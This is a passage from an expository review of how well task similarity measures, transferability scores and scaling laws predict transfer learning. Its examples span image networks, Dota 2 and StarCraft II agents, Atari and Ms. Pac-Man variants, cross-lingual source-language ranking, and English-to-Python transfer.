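Kim and colleagues then used the measurements to rank sources for a task they had held out of the collection. Their method, TaskShop, uses the text of up to 32 examples of the held-out task to estimate how similar it is to each of the other tasks. It then combines these estimates with the measured transfers among the other tasks. On a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking, TaskShop scored 71.5, compared with 64.5 for text similarity alone.

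Most of the improvement came on commonsense questions and on entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), the two categories with the most tasks. There was almost no improvement on paraphrases or word meanings. Kim and colleagues hid one task at a time, so every hidden task still had at least one related task in the collection. They acknowledge that adding an entirely new form of task would require new transfer runs.

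### A fixed list that beats the scores

Researchers usually test scores for image networks on a standard benchmark of 11 networks and a handful of datasets. They judge each score by a rank correlation that gives extra weight to the top networks. In October 2025, Singh and colleagues showed that this benchmark is an easy test. Seven of the 11 networks are different sizes of two designs, ResNet and DenseNet, and larger versions predictably beat smaller ones. The largest ResNet came first on eight of ten datasets.

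Singh and colleagues therefore wrote down one fixed order, mainly by size, and used it for every dataset without looking at the target data. Its rank correlation averaged 0.91 over six datasets. LogME, the best of six published scores, averaged 0.57, while H-score and a refinement of LEEP both averaged 0.55. H-score equalled the fixed list on one dataset, and no score beat the list on any. The list alternates between the two designs, a choice that may have been partly informed by hindsight. Even so, a score computed from the target data should easily beat a list made without it.

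When Singh and colleagues removed the two largest versions of each of these designs, most scores became much less accurate. On all but two datasets, every score's correlation fell below 0.6. The gap between two networks' scores was also a poor guide to the gap in their accuracy. On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, a gap of 0.09 in LogME could mean a difference in accuracy of 0.5 or 2.5 percentage points, which matters to someone deciding whether a better network is worth its running costs.

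These tests covered scores that need the source network but not its training data. Singh and colleagues also state that source-dependent scores such as OTCE, which compare the source data with the target data, are unreliable when the two datasets differ greatly. They give the example of comparing the whole of a large ImageNet collection with a dataset of cars. They offer no experiment to support this claim, so it is an expert judgement.

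*Platonic Task Arithmetic* (Park and Cho, 2026) examines transfer between models that learn the same task. Park and Cho fine-tuned six image–text models on eight tasks. For each model and task, they recorded how fine-tuning changed the strength of the match between a set of images and a set of class names. They can use this record, which they call a task descriptor, to transfer what one model has learned to another model with a different design. On average, descriptors of the same task from different models agreed about twice as closely as descriptors of different tasks from the same model, which shows that the descriptors carry information about the task.

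In Park and Cho's comparison of five possible donor models, close agreement between a donor's descriptor and the one that the receiving model would produce through its own fine-tuning was a weak guide to the best donor. The donor with the closest agreement was the best in only 10 of 32 cases, and guessing would give 6.4. Agreement was almost equal for recognising cars (0.81) and classifying satellite images (0.79), but using another model's descriptor lost 61 per cent of the achievable gain on cars and 11 per cent on satellite images. The figure for cars is less dependable because the achievable gain there was small.

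Park and Cho also compared the edits that the descriptors produce in the receiving model. Agreement between these edits tracked the losses better, with a rank correlation of −0.62 instead of −0.26, but it identified the best donor in only 9 of the 32 cases. Both comparisons require the receiving model to have already learned the task, so neither could forecast transfer in advance, however accurate it was. Park and Cho say that agreement between descriptors does not forecast how well a particular source will serve a particular target.

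### From a ranking to an amount

A score could rank similar candidates perfectly and still not predict how changing the source task would affect performance. When Nguyen and colleagues tested whether LEEP could choose between networks, all nine candidates had trained on ImageNet but differed in design and size. A correct ranking would therefore show which ImageNet network to use, but not how much ImageNet helps or what would happen with a very different source. LEEP predicted accuracy well when they retrained only the final layer, but none of the scores they tried did well when they fine-tuned the whole network.

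LEEP also does not include a comparison with a network trained from scratch. Nguyen and colleagues found that tasks with higher scores tended to benefit more from pretraining, but they showed this for averages over groups of tasks, each drawn from a single image dataset. Converting a score into percentage points, like converting a distance between datasets, requires fitting a line to measured transfers, and for a distant pair of tasks there may be no similar pairs to measure.

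LEEP also becomes less informative as the target task moves away from the network's training data. Nguyen and colleagues expect the network's predictions to become vaguer, which lowers the score towards that of a network whose predictions carry no information about the target labels. Two source networks can both score near this floor even if only one has features that a new final layer could use. No score can be computed for Dota 2 or StarCraft II, because neither game comes with a fixed set of labelled examples.

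These scores can be useful even if they only rank the candidates. Singh and colleagues define the task as putting the best network at the top of the list. An engineer can fine-tune the first two or three and measure their accuracy directly, so it doesn't matter that the scores have no useful units. The results of Vu and colleagues show that such a shortlist can save a lot of work. But a ranking doesn't forecast the amount of transfer, and the score still has to beat the simplest alternative. If the candidates differ mainly in size, an engineer may do better to pick the largest one that the budget allows.

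## Games: from Dota 2 to StarCraft II

In 2019, AI agents reached a professional standard in both Dota 2 and StarCraft II. OpenAI's agent, OpenAI Five, beat the Dota 2 world champions, and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the highest league in StarCraft II. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the first agent, and Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe the second. From their accounts we can set the two games side by side as MDPs:

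| | Dota 2, as OpenAI Five played it | StarCraft II, as AlphaStar played it |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | About 16,000 values per step, describing heroes, buildings and other features | An overview map and a list of visible units with their attributes |
| Choices per step | 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the hero | About 10²⁶ |
| Length of a match | About 45 minutes and 20,000 decisions | About 10 minutes and thousands of actions |
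| Hidden information | Everything away from the team's own units and buildings | Enemy units out of sight, and some details of units outside the camera view |
| Sides | Two teams of five heroes, with a copy of the same network controlling each hero | One player against another |
| Reward in training | Winning, plus extras for events such as deaths and collecting resources, minus the other team's reward | Winning, sometimes plus a reward for following a human strategy |

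To a person, Dota 2 and StarCraft II have a lot in common. In both, players gather resources, build up their strength and fight over a map they can only partly see. Berner and colleagues call AlphaStar particularly relevant to their work on Dota 2 because StarCraft II also combines real-time play, imperfect information and long time horizons. AlphaStar and the Dota 2 agent both used an LSTM, a type of network with a memory, to keep track of what they had seen.

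No formula turns this list into an amount of transfer. Its rows have no common unit, so nobody can say how much weight to give a partly hidden map compared with a similar reward. The entries also depend on how one counts. A Dota 2 match lasts more than four times as many minutes as a StarCraft II match, but both run for tens of thousands of game-engine steps. The number of choices per step depends on how engineers divided up the possible commands.

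A more serious problem is that two games can share a feature that the agent never had to learn. *StarCraft II* (2017), which introduced the game as a test for RL, describes each player as controlling hundreds of units that have to work together. Some items in Dota 2 also let a player control several units at once, but OpenAI removed them to avoid the extra complexity. A hand-written script, not the network, decided the order in which heroes bought items. So OpenAI Five never practised two of the parts of Dota 2 that most resemble commanding an army and planning production in StarCraft II. Someone predicting transfer from the games' rules would wrongly assume it had those skills.

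### What the two projects measured

OpenAI measured a kind of transfer between versions of Dota 2. The game's publisher kept changing the rules, and OpenAI kept changing the network's inputs, actions and size. Training from scratch each time would have been too expensive, so Berner and colleagues developed methods, which they call surgery, for carrying the old agent over. When they added an input, they set the weights leading from it to zero, so the agent ignored it at first and played exactly as before. Further training could then change those weights if the input was useful.

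New actions and rules were harder, because the agent could not ignore them. Where possible, Berner and colleagues introduced these changes in a small share of practice games and gradually raised the share to 100 per cent. They learned this caution from "buyback", which lets a player pay to revive a dead hero. When they gave the network control of buyback all at once, it used the action badly. The agent then adapted its whole strategy to matches in which both sides misused buyback, and its overall skill dropped.

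In ten months, OpenAI performed more than twenty successful "surgeries", which adapted the trained Dota 2 agent to changes in its model or environment. It moved the agent to a new version of the game only eight days before the agent played the world champions. It reversed some other surgeries after training failed. Even between versions of the same game, OpenAI found out by trial which changes the agent could handle.

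Berner and colleagues later trained a new agent from scratch on the final version. It used about a fifth of the computation and won over 98 per cent of its matches against the final OpenAI Five. The carried-over agent had levelled off at a lower standard, so surgery gave a very large head start but seems to have lowered the final performance. However, the new agent also benefited from what the team had learned about training settings over ten months. Wang and colleagues require an identical algorithm in both cases to measure negative transfer, and this comparison doesn't meet that requirement. Berner and colleagues concluded that they would have had no reason to start on a different version if they had had the final one from the beginning.

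Neither project reported training an agent on one game and testing it on the other, and nobody else appears to have published such an experiment. According to DeepMind (2019), AlphaStar's final training run started only from agents that had learned by imitating human matches, not from earlier versions of AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues also trained a separate main agent for each of StarCraft II's three races, the factions a player can choose.

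Both groups expected their methods to work in other domains, but this would involve training a new agent rather than transferring what an existing agent had learned. The success of similar methods in both games therefore doesn't show whether a network trained on Dota 2 would learn StarCraft II faster than an untrained one.

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for StarCraft by Abstract Forward Models and Transfer Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2019) transferred an agent into StarCraft II from a game they had built for the purpose, a drastically simplified StarCraft II with rules for resources, production and combat. After practising there, the agent learned to win 99 per cent of its matches against the strongest non-cheating opponent that comes with the real game. The training took 1.08 hours on one ordinary machine, which Liu and colleagues describe as up to nearly 100 times faster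 than earlier approaches.

In principle, an agent could move between any two games if it had one function to translate states and another to translate actions. Liu and colleagues say these functions are intractable to calculate. Instead, they designed the simple game so that its features were a subset of the real game's and its actions had the same meaning. They later added a network that can handle differences in states and actions. The transfer is useful, but it depends on people who knew StarCraft II well and made the simple game similar in the ways that mattered.

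### Calculating the distance between two games

Bisimulation metrics are meant to replace this kind of human judgement with a calculation. Two states count as close if the same actions bring similar rewards in both and lead to states that are also close. Because this definition refers to itself, researchers calculate the distances in rounds.

Consider two tiny games, A and B. Each has two states, because a mine is either open or closed, and each has two buttons. In game A, pressing button 1 while the mine is open earns a point, and the mine stays open. In game B, it also earns a point, but half the time the mine then closes for good. Button 2 does nothing, and neither button does anything once the mine is closed. Suppose also that a point on the next turn is worth half as much as a point now. The distance between a state s in A and a state t in B is then

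d(s, t) = the largest value, over the two buttons, of |reward in s − reward in t| + ½ × (distance between the next states).

If the next state depends on chance, the last distance is the optimal-transport cost between the two sets of probabilities. Starting with every distance at zero and applying the formula repeatedly gives:

| Round | A open and B closed | A open and B open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
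| 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.44 |
| Limit | 2 | 0.67 |

The first round counts only immediate rewards. An open mine in A gives one point and a closed mine in B gives none, so they are 1 apart, while the two open mines are at distance 0. The second round also counts the next step. After button 1, the mine in B is closed with probability ½, and a closed mine in B is 1 away from an open mine in A, so the two open mines are now ½ × ½ × 1 = 0.25 apart. Later rounds include more future steps, and the distances settle at the values in the last row. The two closed mines stay at distance 0 throughout.

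Comparing whole games requires combining the distances between their states. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Visús, García and Fernández, 2021) mentions two usual methods. The Hausdorff distance finds the nearest counterpart of every state and takes the largest of those distances, here 0.67. The Kantorovich distance is the optimal-transport cost between the two sets of states, which is 0.33 if both states of each game count equally. So even in this example, the distance between the games depends on the choice of method, which has nothing to do with the games.

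With the best play, an open mine is worth 2 points in A and 1.33 points in B, a difference of 0.67. The bisimulation distance between two states is never smaller than the difference in their values. But it doesn't measure how much transfers. An agent that has learned to press button 1 in A already plays B perfectly, even though the distance is above zero.

A third game could be the same as A except that the buttons are swapped. The distance between the open mines is 2, the same as between an open mine and a worthless one. An agent trained on A would earn nothing in the third game until it tried the other button, and how soon it did so would depend on how it explores. Homomorphism metrics can match an action in one game with a different action in the other, so they would put these two games at distance 0, even though the agent would start by pressing the wrong button.

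The calculation is infeasible for Dota 2 in any case, because it needs a distance for every pair of states. Even if each of OpenAI Five's 16,000 inputs could only be on or off, the number of conceivable observations would have more than 4,800 digits. Most of those observations could never occur in a match, but nobody could list the rest.

Other measures avoid some of these requirements and add their own. These are the main families that Visús and colleagues distinguish:

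| Family | What it compares | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation and homomorphism | Rewards and next states, for every pair of states | Complete models of both games and, for bisimulation, the same actions |
| Graph matching | The structure of the two games, drawn as graphs | Complete models of both games |
| Compliance | How likely the source game is to produce experience recorded in the target game | Recorded play from both games, with the same states and actions |
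| Transition models | How well a model learned from one game predicts what happens next in the other | Recorded play from both games, with comparable states |
| Reward comparison | The rewards for the same action in the same state | Known rewards, with shared states and actions |
| State overlap | How many states of one game also appear in the other | Shared states |
| Policy similarity | What two trained agents have learned | An agent at least partly trained on each game |
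| Reuse gain | Performance with and without transfer | All or part of the transfer experiment |

Several of these measures need shared states or actions, which Dota 2 and StarCraft II lack unless someone designs a mapping between the two games. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) uses a dataset of millions of human StarCraft II matches, but the game has so many possible actions that it is almost impossible for any dataset to cover most combinations of situation and action. The last two families of measures in the table do not need a model of either game, but they require training on the target game.

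Visús and colleagues require only that a task distance rank source tasks. They know of no guarantee that the nearest source is near enough to help. They also think there is probably no best universal measure, because different transfer methods use different kinds of similarity.

### Which transfers researchers have tried

Published transfer results are a poor sample of possible task pairs, which is a problem for anyone who tries instead to predict transfer from patterns in past measurements. Müller-Brockhausen and colleagues surveyed 270 papers on transfer in RL and found that researchers had chosen the source task by hand in 137 of them. Another 48 used every available source, and 32 offered the agent a library of tasks to choose from. People usually choose a source because they expect it to help, so a forecaster who learned from these papers would probably be too optimistic about an arbitrary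 pair of tasks.

Most of the papers also stayed within one domain and made only small changes to the task. Source and target most often differed in how the environment responds to actions (115 papers), the position of the goal (95) and the starting position (91). Only 43 papers changed the set of actions. Transfer between domains worked best when the domains were similar, such as from Mountain Car, where an agent drives an underpowered car up a hill, to CartPole, where it balances a pole on a moving cart.

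Müller-Brockhausen and colleagues called for a universal measure of similarity between tasks, although they acknowledged that no existing measure covers every kind of similarity. They also proposed a shared database of transfer experiments, which researchers could use to train a network to predict how likely a new transfer is to succeed.

Sinapov, Narvekar and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Inter-Task Transferability in the Absence of Target Task Samples*, had already done something similar within a single game. They made 192 versions of Ms. Pac-Man by combining four mazes, four numbers of ghosts, four settings for how much the ghosts slow down when they become edible, and three kinds of ghost behaviour. Their agents played over 170 million games to measure the head start that training on each version gave on every other version, across 36,672 ordered pairs.

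Sinapov and colleagues then trained a model to predict the head start from descriptions of the two versions, such as the number of ghosts and the layout of the maze. They tested it on versions they had left out of training. The correlation between predicted and measured head starts was 0.54 to 0.66 for a simple linear model, depending on how many early games they counted, and 0.74 to 0.87 for a model tree, which can fit different formulas to different groups of tasks.

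This comes closer to a real forecast than any distance between MDPs, because the model predicts an amount in points, which can be negative, without needing any play on the target. It also chose better sources than a rule that picked the version with the most similar description. The linear model tended to choose better sources than the model tree, even though its predictions correlated less well with the results, so a model that predicts amounts better overall can still be worse at finding the best source.

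The test was still easy. Each version differs from 11 others in only one setting, and on average about ten of those would have been in the training data. The fourth maze was also much harder than the others, and agents playing in it were much more likely to benefit from transfer. Some of the correlation may therefore come from recognising the hard maze, much as transferability scores for image networks benefit from differences in the number of classes. The model also cannot make a prediction for StarCraft II, because it relies on descriptions of features such as ghosts and power pills, which StarCraft II does not have.

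Small changes to a game can also combine in awkward ways. In *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) studied 72 versions of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway that the original Atari designers supplied for human players. The designers made these versions by combining a few changes, such as faster bombs, invisible aliens or heavier traffic. All versions use the same screen format and 18 actions, so conditions for transfer are very favourable.

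Rusu and colleagues trained agents on the basic version of each game and tested them on the others without further training. A surprising amount transferred, but the amount varied widely between versions. In all three games, the effect of one change depended on which other changes were present. As an invented example, if faster bombs alone lowered an agent's score by 10 points and invisible aliens alone lowered it by 20, both together might lower it by 15 or 60. Adding up separately measured effects will therefore give wrong forecasts. This may be one reason the model tree did better than the linear model on Ms. Pac-Man.

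In Timed Breakout, the player has to clear one wall as fast as possible. The ball and bricks behave as they do in the basic game, but the screen shows the time instead of the score. Agents trained on the basic game sometimes outscored agents trained on the timed version. Rusu and colleagues were surprised at how badly agents learned the timed version, so the result reflects the weakness of the comparison agents as well as the strength of transfer. Anyone forecasting it would have had to anticipate both.

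The basic game was often not the best source for a given version. In all three games, choosing at random among the three best sources gave a median score of over 40 per cent of what agents trained on the target achieved. But finding those three sources requires testing the candidates on the target. A little training on the target was a good alternative. With a twentieth of the usual amount, agents from the basic game did better in most cases than they had without it, and better than new agents given the same short training.

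### Agents that play many games

Newer agents can play very different games without a separate set of commands for each. In November 2025, Google DeepMind introduced SIMA 2, an agent built on its Gemini language model. It processes images of the screen, takes instructions in ordinary language and operates a virtual keyboard and mouse, so one game's commands don't have to be translated into another's. DeepMind tested it on games left out of its training, including ASKA, a survival game about Vikings, and a research version of Minecraft. SIMA 2 completed more tasks in these games than its predecessor had.

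This is zero-shot transfer between different games, which would not have been well defined for OpenAI Five. But DeepMind found the success rates by running the agent, not by predicting them. The tests also measured whether the agent could carry out instructions, which is a different skill from beating a strong opponent at StarCraft II. And although the agent had not practised Minecraft, the game was probably not new to it, since Gemini's pretraining probably included a lot of text about Minecraft.

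A common interface makes forecasts easier to test. A developer could describe each game by its camera view, controls and types of task, then fit a model to past success rates, as Sinapov and colleagues did for Ms. Pac-Man. Before running the agent on a new game, the developer could publish a predicted range for its success rate, adding to the record of forecasts with each release.

Language models extend the common interface because they can read the rules of a game and reply with a move in text, so the same model can also be used for mathematics or puzzles. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on over 2,000 publications, describes a split between research that relies on language models and research on generalising within a particular domain. It also warns that agents with superhuman scores on one benchmark can fail badly after minor changes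 to the environment.

Luo and colleagues attribute helpful transfer to shared sub-skills or representations, and harmful transfer to competing objectives or conflicting network updates. These are plausible explanations of results that researchers already have. To predict transfer from Dota 2 to StarCraft II this way, someone would have to identify the sub-skills OpenAI Five had actually learned, rather than those Dota 2 normally demands, and estimate how much each would help in StarCraft II.

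## Languages and code: transfer measured as an amount of data

Languages are a fairer test than games of whether distance predicts transfer, because linguists had described thousands of languages in common terms before anyone trained a neural network on them. A distance computed from those descriptions is fixed in advance, requires no target data and doesn't depend on the model. Researchers have also measured transfer between thousands of pairs of languages, so they can compare the distances with those measurements.

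### Languages as lists of features

The World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS) is a database of facts about grammar and sound, such as whether verbs usually come before their objects. A larger database, URIEL, combines WALS with other sources, including Glottolog, which records languages' family trees and locations, and PHOIBLE, which lists their speech sounds. *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity* (2024) explains that URIEL describes each language's structure as a list of ones and zeros. *URIEL+* (2024) introduced an expanded version that keeps this format.

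Suppose there are only five features. Language A has the first, second and fourth, and language B has the first, fourth and fifth. Each has three features and they share two, so their cosine similarity, a standard measure of overlap between lists, is 2/3. Their cosine distance is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. This distance ranges from 0 for languages with identical lists to 1 for languages with no features in common.

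Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Choosing Transfer Languages for Cross-Lingual Learning*, used six distances from URIEL:

- Geographic distance is how far apart the languages are on the Earth's surface, as a share of the greatest possible distance.
- Genetic distance comes from their positions in the family tree.
- Syntactic, phonological and inventory distances are cosine distances between lists of grammatical features, sound patterns and individual speech sounds.
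- Featural distance is the cosine distance between lists that combine all of these features.

*A Reproducibility Study* notes that one description of URIEL gives the formula as cosine distance and another as the angle between the lists. Both formulas rank pairs of languages in the same order. A bigger problem is that some languages have no entries at all for some kinds of feature. *Modality Matching Matters* (2025) also objects to treating locations, family trees and grammar as the same kind of list when their structures are so different.

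### How well the distances predict transfer

Lin and colleagues measured transfer on four tasks: translating into English, linking names to entries in an English knowledge base, labelling words by part of speech, and parsing (working out how the words in a sentence depend on each other). The translation experiments alone covered 2,862 ordered pairs of languages. For each target language, they ranked the possible source languages by one predictor at a time, then scored the top three from 0 to 100, where 100 means the three best sources in the right order.

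They also trained a ranking model, LangRank, on the measured results for other target languages. It combines the distances with statistics about the datasets, such as their size and how many words they share.

| Predictor | Translation | Name linking | Word labelling | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic distance | 24.2 | 50.9 | 14.8 | 32.0 |
| Geographic distance | 15.1 | 49.5 | 15.7 | 46.4 |
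| Syntactic distance | 14.8 | 46.4 | 4.1 | 22.9 |
| Word overlap | 28.6 | 30.7 | 13.4 | 52.3 |
| Size of source dataset relative to target | 3.7 | 0.3 | 9.5 | 24.8 |
| LangRank, distances only | 32.6 | 58.1 | 16.6 | 59.6 |
| LangRank, dataset statistics only | 53.7 | 17.0 | 26.5 | 65.0 |
| LangRank, everything | 51.1 | 63.0 | 28.9 | 65.0 |

Word overlap, which can be computed without linguistic knowledge, predicted transfer better than any measure of distance between languages, in both translation and parsing. Dataset size was a poor predictor on its own but useful when combined with others. Syntactic distance was a poor predictor even for parsing, which tests grammar. Geographic distance scored twice as high on parsing, perhaps because neighbouring languages often share ancestry and vocabulary as well.

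The distance between two languages can be a misleading guide to transfer. For Bengali translation, ranking sources by geographic distance selected Burmese, Hindi and Marathi, which actually came 30th, 27th and 41st among the possible sources. The best two were Hungarian and Turkish, which are not related to Bengali. Both were good sources for many targets, which Lin and colleagues suggest may be because of the size and difficulty of their datasets. LangRank selected both for Bengali because it had learned to default to them when no source was a good match.

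LangRank failed when its training data contained nothing similar to the target. In name linking, it chose the best source for seven of nine target languages. The exceptions, Telugu and Uyghur, had no structurally similar languages in the small training set. For Telugu, LangRank's second choice was Oromo, which was actually the 40th-best source.

Ng, Rifandi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer*, ran a much larger test, with ten tasks and two multilingual language models. They fine-tuned each model on a task in one language and tested it in others without further training. Their measure is the percentage of performance lost by following a recommendation instead of using the best source. If the recommended source gives a score of 60 and the best would have given 80, the loss is 25 per cent. These are average losses for one of the models,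 XLM-R, on five of the tasks:

| Method | Topics, SIB-200 | Topics, Taxi1500 | Word labelling | Finding names | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use English | 13.0 | 44.9 | 24.8 | 21.8 | 35.8 |
| Genetic distance | 23.9 | 63.1 | 22.2 | 18.2 | 32.1 |
| Geographic distance | 31.4 | 39.1 | 26.9 | 16.4 | 34.3 |
| Average of six distances | 27.9 | 29.9 | 15.7 | 13.4 | 27.1 |
| Trained ranking model | 24.9 | 10.0 | 19.0 | 14.5 | 23.8 |

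SIB-200 and Taxi1500 both test whether a model can identify the topic of a text. Always transferring from English beat every other method on SIB-200 but lost almost half the achievable performance on Taxi1500. So knowing the type of task isn't enough to choose a simple rule for picking the source language. Averaging six distances between languages (structure, ancestry, location, writing system, basic vocabulary and Wikipedia size) gave more consistent results across tasks than using only one.

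The trained model was usually even better, particularly for languages with little data. But Ng and colleagues had to fit it separately for each task and model, using measured transfer to other target languages. They recommend the trained model when such measurements exist and the average distance otherwise.

Another option is to look at what a model has learned. *Model-Based Ranking of Source Languages for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) argues that fixed descriptions of languages can't fully capture how a particular model represents them. For example, a source language that seems ideal from its description is useless if the model can't encode its script. The paper's method, NNRank, compares a model's internal representations of texts in different languages.

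Ng and colleagues tried NNRank with 100 Bible verses in each language. It predicted transfer about as well overall as the average distance did, but worse for languages with little data. This isn't a full test of the argument, because they took the representations from mBERT rather than from the two models whose transfer they were predicting.

### What pretraining is worth in target data

A ranking of source languages doesn't show how much any of them helps. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the amount by asking how much target data pretraining replaces. They studied transfer from ordinary text, mostly English, to the programming language Python:

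1. They trained models of many sizes from scratch on different amounts of Python. For each one they recorded the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text.
2. They pretrained models of the same sizes on text, then fine-tuned them on Python.
3. For each fine-tuned model, they worked out how much Python a model of the same size would need to reach the same loss from scratch.
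4. They subtracted the Python that the fine-tuned model had seen. The remainder is the effective data transferred.

This comparison holds the model's size and design constant. It also partly provides the common unit that game scores lack, because pretraining that is equivalent to having ten times as much target data means much the same for one target as for another.

When Python data was scarce, the results followed a power law:

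effective data transferred = k × (fine-tuning data)^α × (model size)^β.

For transfer from text to Python, Hernandez and colleagues found that k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38, with data in characters and model size in parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Take a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python. The formula gives

19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters.

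Pretraining is therefore equivalent to about 475 times as much Python as the model saw in fine-tuning. For the same example, Hernandez and colleagues read a factor of about 1,000 from their measured curves. The law fits the overall trend over several orders of magnitude, but its estimate here is about half the measured one, even though its constants were fitted to this same pair.

A model ten times larger would get 2.4 times as much from pretraining, or about 340 million characters. Ten times more Python for fine-tuning would raise the amount transferred by only half, to about 215 million characters. Pretraining would then be worth 72 times the fine-tuning data instead of 475 times, because the amount transferred grows more slowly than the fine-tuning data.

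Hernandez and colleagues repeated the experiment with a pretraining mixture that was half text and half code in languages other than Python. The constant k rose to 210,000, α fell to 0.096 and β stayed at 0.38. In the worked example, pretraining on the mixture is worth about 546 million characters, almost four times as much as pretraining on text alone. They treat α as a measure of how close the source is to the target, with smaller values meaning closer. They suggest that β depends on the target and the type of model but not on the source, although they had only two sources to compare.

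The researchers had expected the code added to the mixture to multiply the effective data by more than ten when a very large model sees only a few examples of Python, but their fitted constants put the factor at about seven for 300 characters of examples. This figure is an extrapolation, but it suggests that even experts who know both datasets can misjudge the size of such an effect.

Some of the apparent transfer could have come from Python code hidden in the ordinary text. Without fine-tuning, the larger models did about as well on Python as if it had made up 0.3 per cent of that text. If hidden code were the whole explanation, adding another 0.3 per cent should have doubled the effective data. The effective data instead increased 4.5-fold, so Hernandez and colleagues concluded that most of the effect was real transfer.

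The formula can't represent negative transfer, because it always gives a positive number. When Python data was plentiful, small pretrained models performed worse than models trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times the data that a new model would need to come close to its best performance. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, as if pretraining had set the weights too firmly to change. They fitted the formula only where data was scarce, so a user has to know beforehand that the target is in that range.

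Hernandez and colleagues consider English and Python distant enough that we can learn something about distant tasks in general from transfer between them. But Python files contain English comments and names, and a single model can read both languages as text. Dota 2 and StarCraft II have no such common format. Hernandez and colleagues also measured transfer to only one target, and they say it is unclear whether the power law would hold for other pairs or for reinforcement learning.

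Christina Kim applied the approach to human languages in *Scaling Laws for Language Transfer Learning*, also in 2021, by fine-tuning models pretrained on English on German, Spanish and Chinese text. The English pretraining helped most with German, then Spanish, then Chinese. This order matches how closely the languages are related to English, since German is a close relative, Spanish is a more distant one and Chinese is unrelated. But Chinese also has a different script and shares few words with English, and three languages are too few to tell which of these differences explains the order.

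### Thirty-eight languages

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, extended the measurements to many more languages. They trained one model on the target language alone and another on an equal mix of source and target, then compared how much text each needed to reach the same loss. Their transfer score is

2 − (text the bilingual model needs ÷ text the monolingual model needs).

The monolingual model trains on 42 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). If the bilingual model needs 84 billion, half of them in the target language, the source language has neither helped nor hurt, and the score is 0. If it needs only 63 billion, 31.5 billion of them in the target language, the score is 0.5. If it needs 105 billion, the score is −0.5.

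The resulting matrix covers 38 languages, or 1,444 combinations including each language with itself. Longpre and colleagues measured these scores directly only for the 90 ordered pairs among ten widely used languages (a footnote in the paper gives 80). They estimated the rest with a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs came from experiments that took less compute, in which they fine-tuned a multilingual model on one language at a time and recorded how its loss changed on all the others.

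The forest saved a lot of computation and did well in tests on the measured pairs, explaining 85 per cent of the variation in scores. But it couldn't be tested on the other 28 languages, which had no direct measurements. Every estimate also uses the results of a fine-tuning run on the source and a test on the target, so the forest doesn't forecast transfer from linguistic descriptions.

Similar languages tended to help each other more. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another, as did Swedish and Norwegian, and Indonesian and Malay. A shared script made the largest difference. Pairs with the same script scored −0.23 on average, and pairs with different scripts scored −0.39. On the scale above, these scores mean that the bilingual model needed about 12 and 20 per cent more target text, respectively, than the monolingual one. A shared language family also improved the score, but by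 less.

Similarity doesn't explain everything in the matrix. English was among the five best sources for 19 of 30 target languages, and Hebrew for 11, although few of the other languages are related to Hebrew or use its script. Urdu and Pashto had clearly negative scores with every other language in the comparison.

Transfer in one direction was also a poor predictor of transfer in the other. Scores were similar both ways for French and Spanish and for Russian and Ukrainian, but very different for Chinese and Farsi and for Russian and Vietnamese. Across all pairs, the correlation between the two directions was −0.11. Most of these scores are random forest estimates, so the estimation may have introduced some of the asymmetry. Even so, a symmetric distance between languages cannot explain this pattern.

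The score for a given pair of languages also rises as models get larger and falls as training goes on. Longpre and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a model that had already trained on 420 languages. The fine-tuned model started well ahead of a new model trained on one language alone, but the new model overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

Longpre and colleagues then added transfer to a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of data. Their version counts each token of a helpful source language as some fraction of a target-language token. They fitted it to models trained on one, two or all 420 languages, and used it to predict losses for other mixtures. It explained 82 per cent of the variation in those losses, compared with 66 per cent when every source language had the same weight.

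This is a real forecast, and it is useful for choosing a mixture of training languages. It works because earlier training runs showed how those languages affect one another. The law has no weights for a language that hasn't appeared in any run.

### The transfer gap

Hernandez and colleagues didn't vary the amount of pretraining. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, did, to estimate what would remain to be learned about a target after unlimited pretraining. Barnett fine-tuned a language model with 2.8 billion parameters from 15 different stages of its pretraining, using a law from earlier work on images:

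loss = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E,

where p is the amount of pretraining and f the amount of fine-tuning data. (The exponents are different quantities from those of Hernandez and colleagues.) As p grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks to nothing and leaves G, the transfer gap. E is the lowest loss that any amount of data could achieve. A large G means that more pretraining can't replace target data.

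| Target data | Transfer gap G | Lowest possible loss E |
|---|---|---|
| Invented biographies from a fictional universe | 2.57 | 0.54 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 1.37 |
| Emails from the company Enron | 0.60 | 1.37 |
| Genome of a house cat | 0.55 | 2.68 |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 1.76 |

By this measure, English text is closer to cat DNA than to a statistics textbook, and slightly closer to cat DNA than to the Enron emails, even though the emails were part of the pretraining data. Barnett had expected a large gap for the genome, and attributes the small one to the genome's high value of E. A DNA sequence is almost random as far as the model can predict, so there is little to learn from it and little left to learn after pretraining.

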